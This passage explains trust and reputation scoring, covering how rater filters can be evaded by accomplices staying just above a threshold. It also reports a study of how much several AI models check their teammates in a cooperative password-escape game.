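The combination's success depends on small differences in trustworthiness. Zhang removed every rater whose trustworthiness was below 0.5, which is also where new raters start, and many of the attackers were only slightly below it. When TRAVOS was used to remove raters, accomplices who began with honest ratings stayed just above 0.5, and the result against the Sybil version of that attack was −0.57. The same cut-off could also remove an honest newcomer whose first ratings look unusual. The sellers in Zhang's tests never changed their behaviour, so a model could pass all six tests and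 still fail against Kerr and Cohen's cheats.

### The cost of never trusting

Checking everything would make a trust score unnecessary. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tests what happens to AI agents that check almost everything. Four agents have to escape from a room by submitting a password with four parts. Each agent starts with four coins, can solve one part itself, and can pay a coin to check another agent's part. An agent that submits a wrong password is eliminated. If nobody submits a password in a round, the game eliminates an agent at random. If the escape succeeds, each surviving agent's score is the number of coins it has left.

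Three of the agents run on the same AI model, and the fourth follows a script that sets when it makes mistakes. Chen measured trust by how much less a model checks its teammates when it remembers earlier games than when it doesn't.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, reliable partner | Score, reliable partner | Score, partner wrong in the first two games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
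| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 3.80 | 2.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 3.79 | 1.92 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 3.44 | 2.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 3.39 | 2.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 3.08 | 2.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly reduced its checking even when its partner was always right. It had the lowest score in all six scenarios, including the one in which the partner made no mistakes, and GPT-5.1 had the highest. In the five scenarios with mistakes, 99% of Gemini's eliminations happened because nobody had submitted a password, and 1% because of a wrong password.

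But more trust wasn't always better. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well as GPT-5.1 with a reliable partner but fell behind both Claude models when the partner failed twice. The timing of failures also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the unreliable partner's part after two failures in a row, compared with 24% when the two failures were further apart. A score that loses a fixed share at each failure instead penalizes spaced-out failures more.

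The samples were small, with ten runs for each scenario with mistakes and five for the one without. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the two smaller models in the test, so it may have hesitated because it played badly in general rather than because it distrusted its partner. Hesitation was also deadly in this game. An agent that checks everything could do better in work where a wrong answer does far more harm than a delay, such as approving a large payment.
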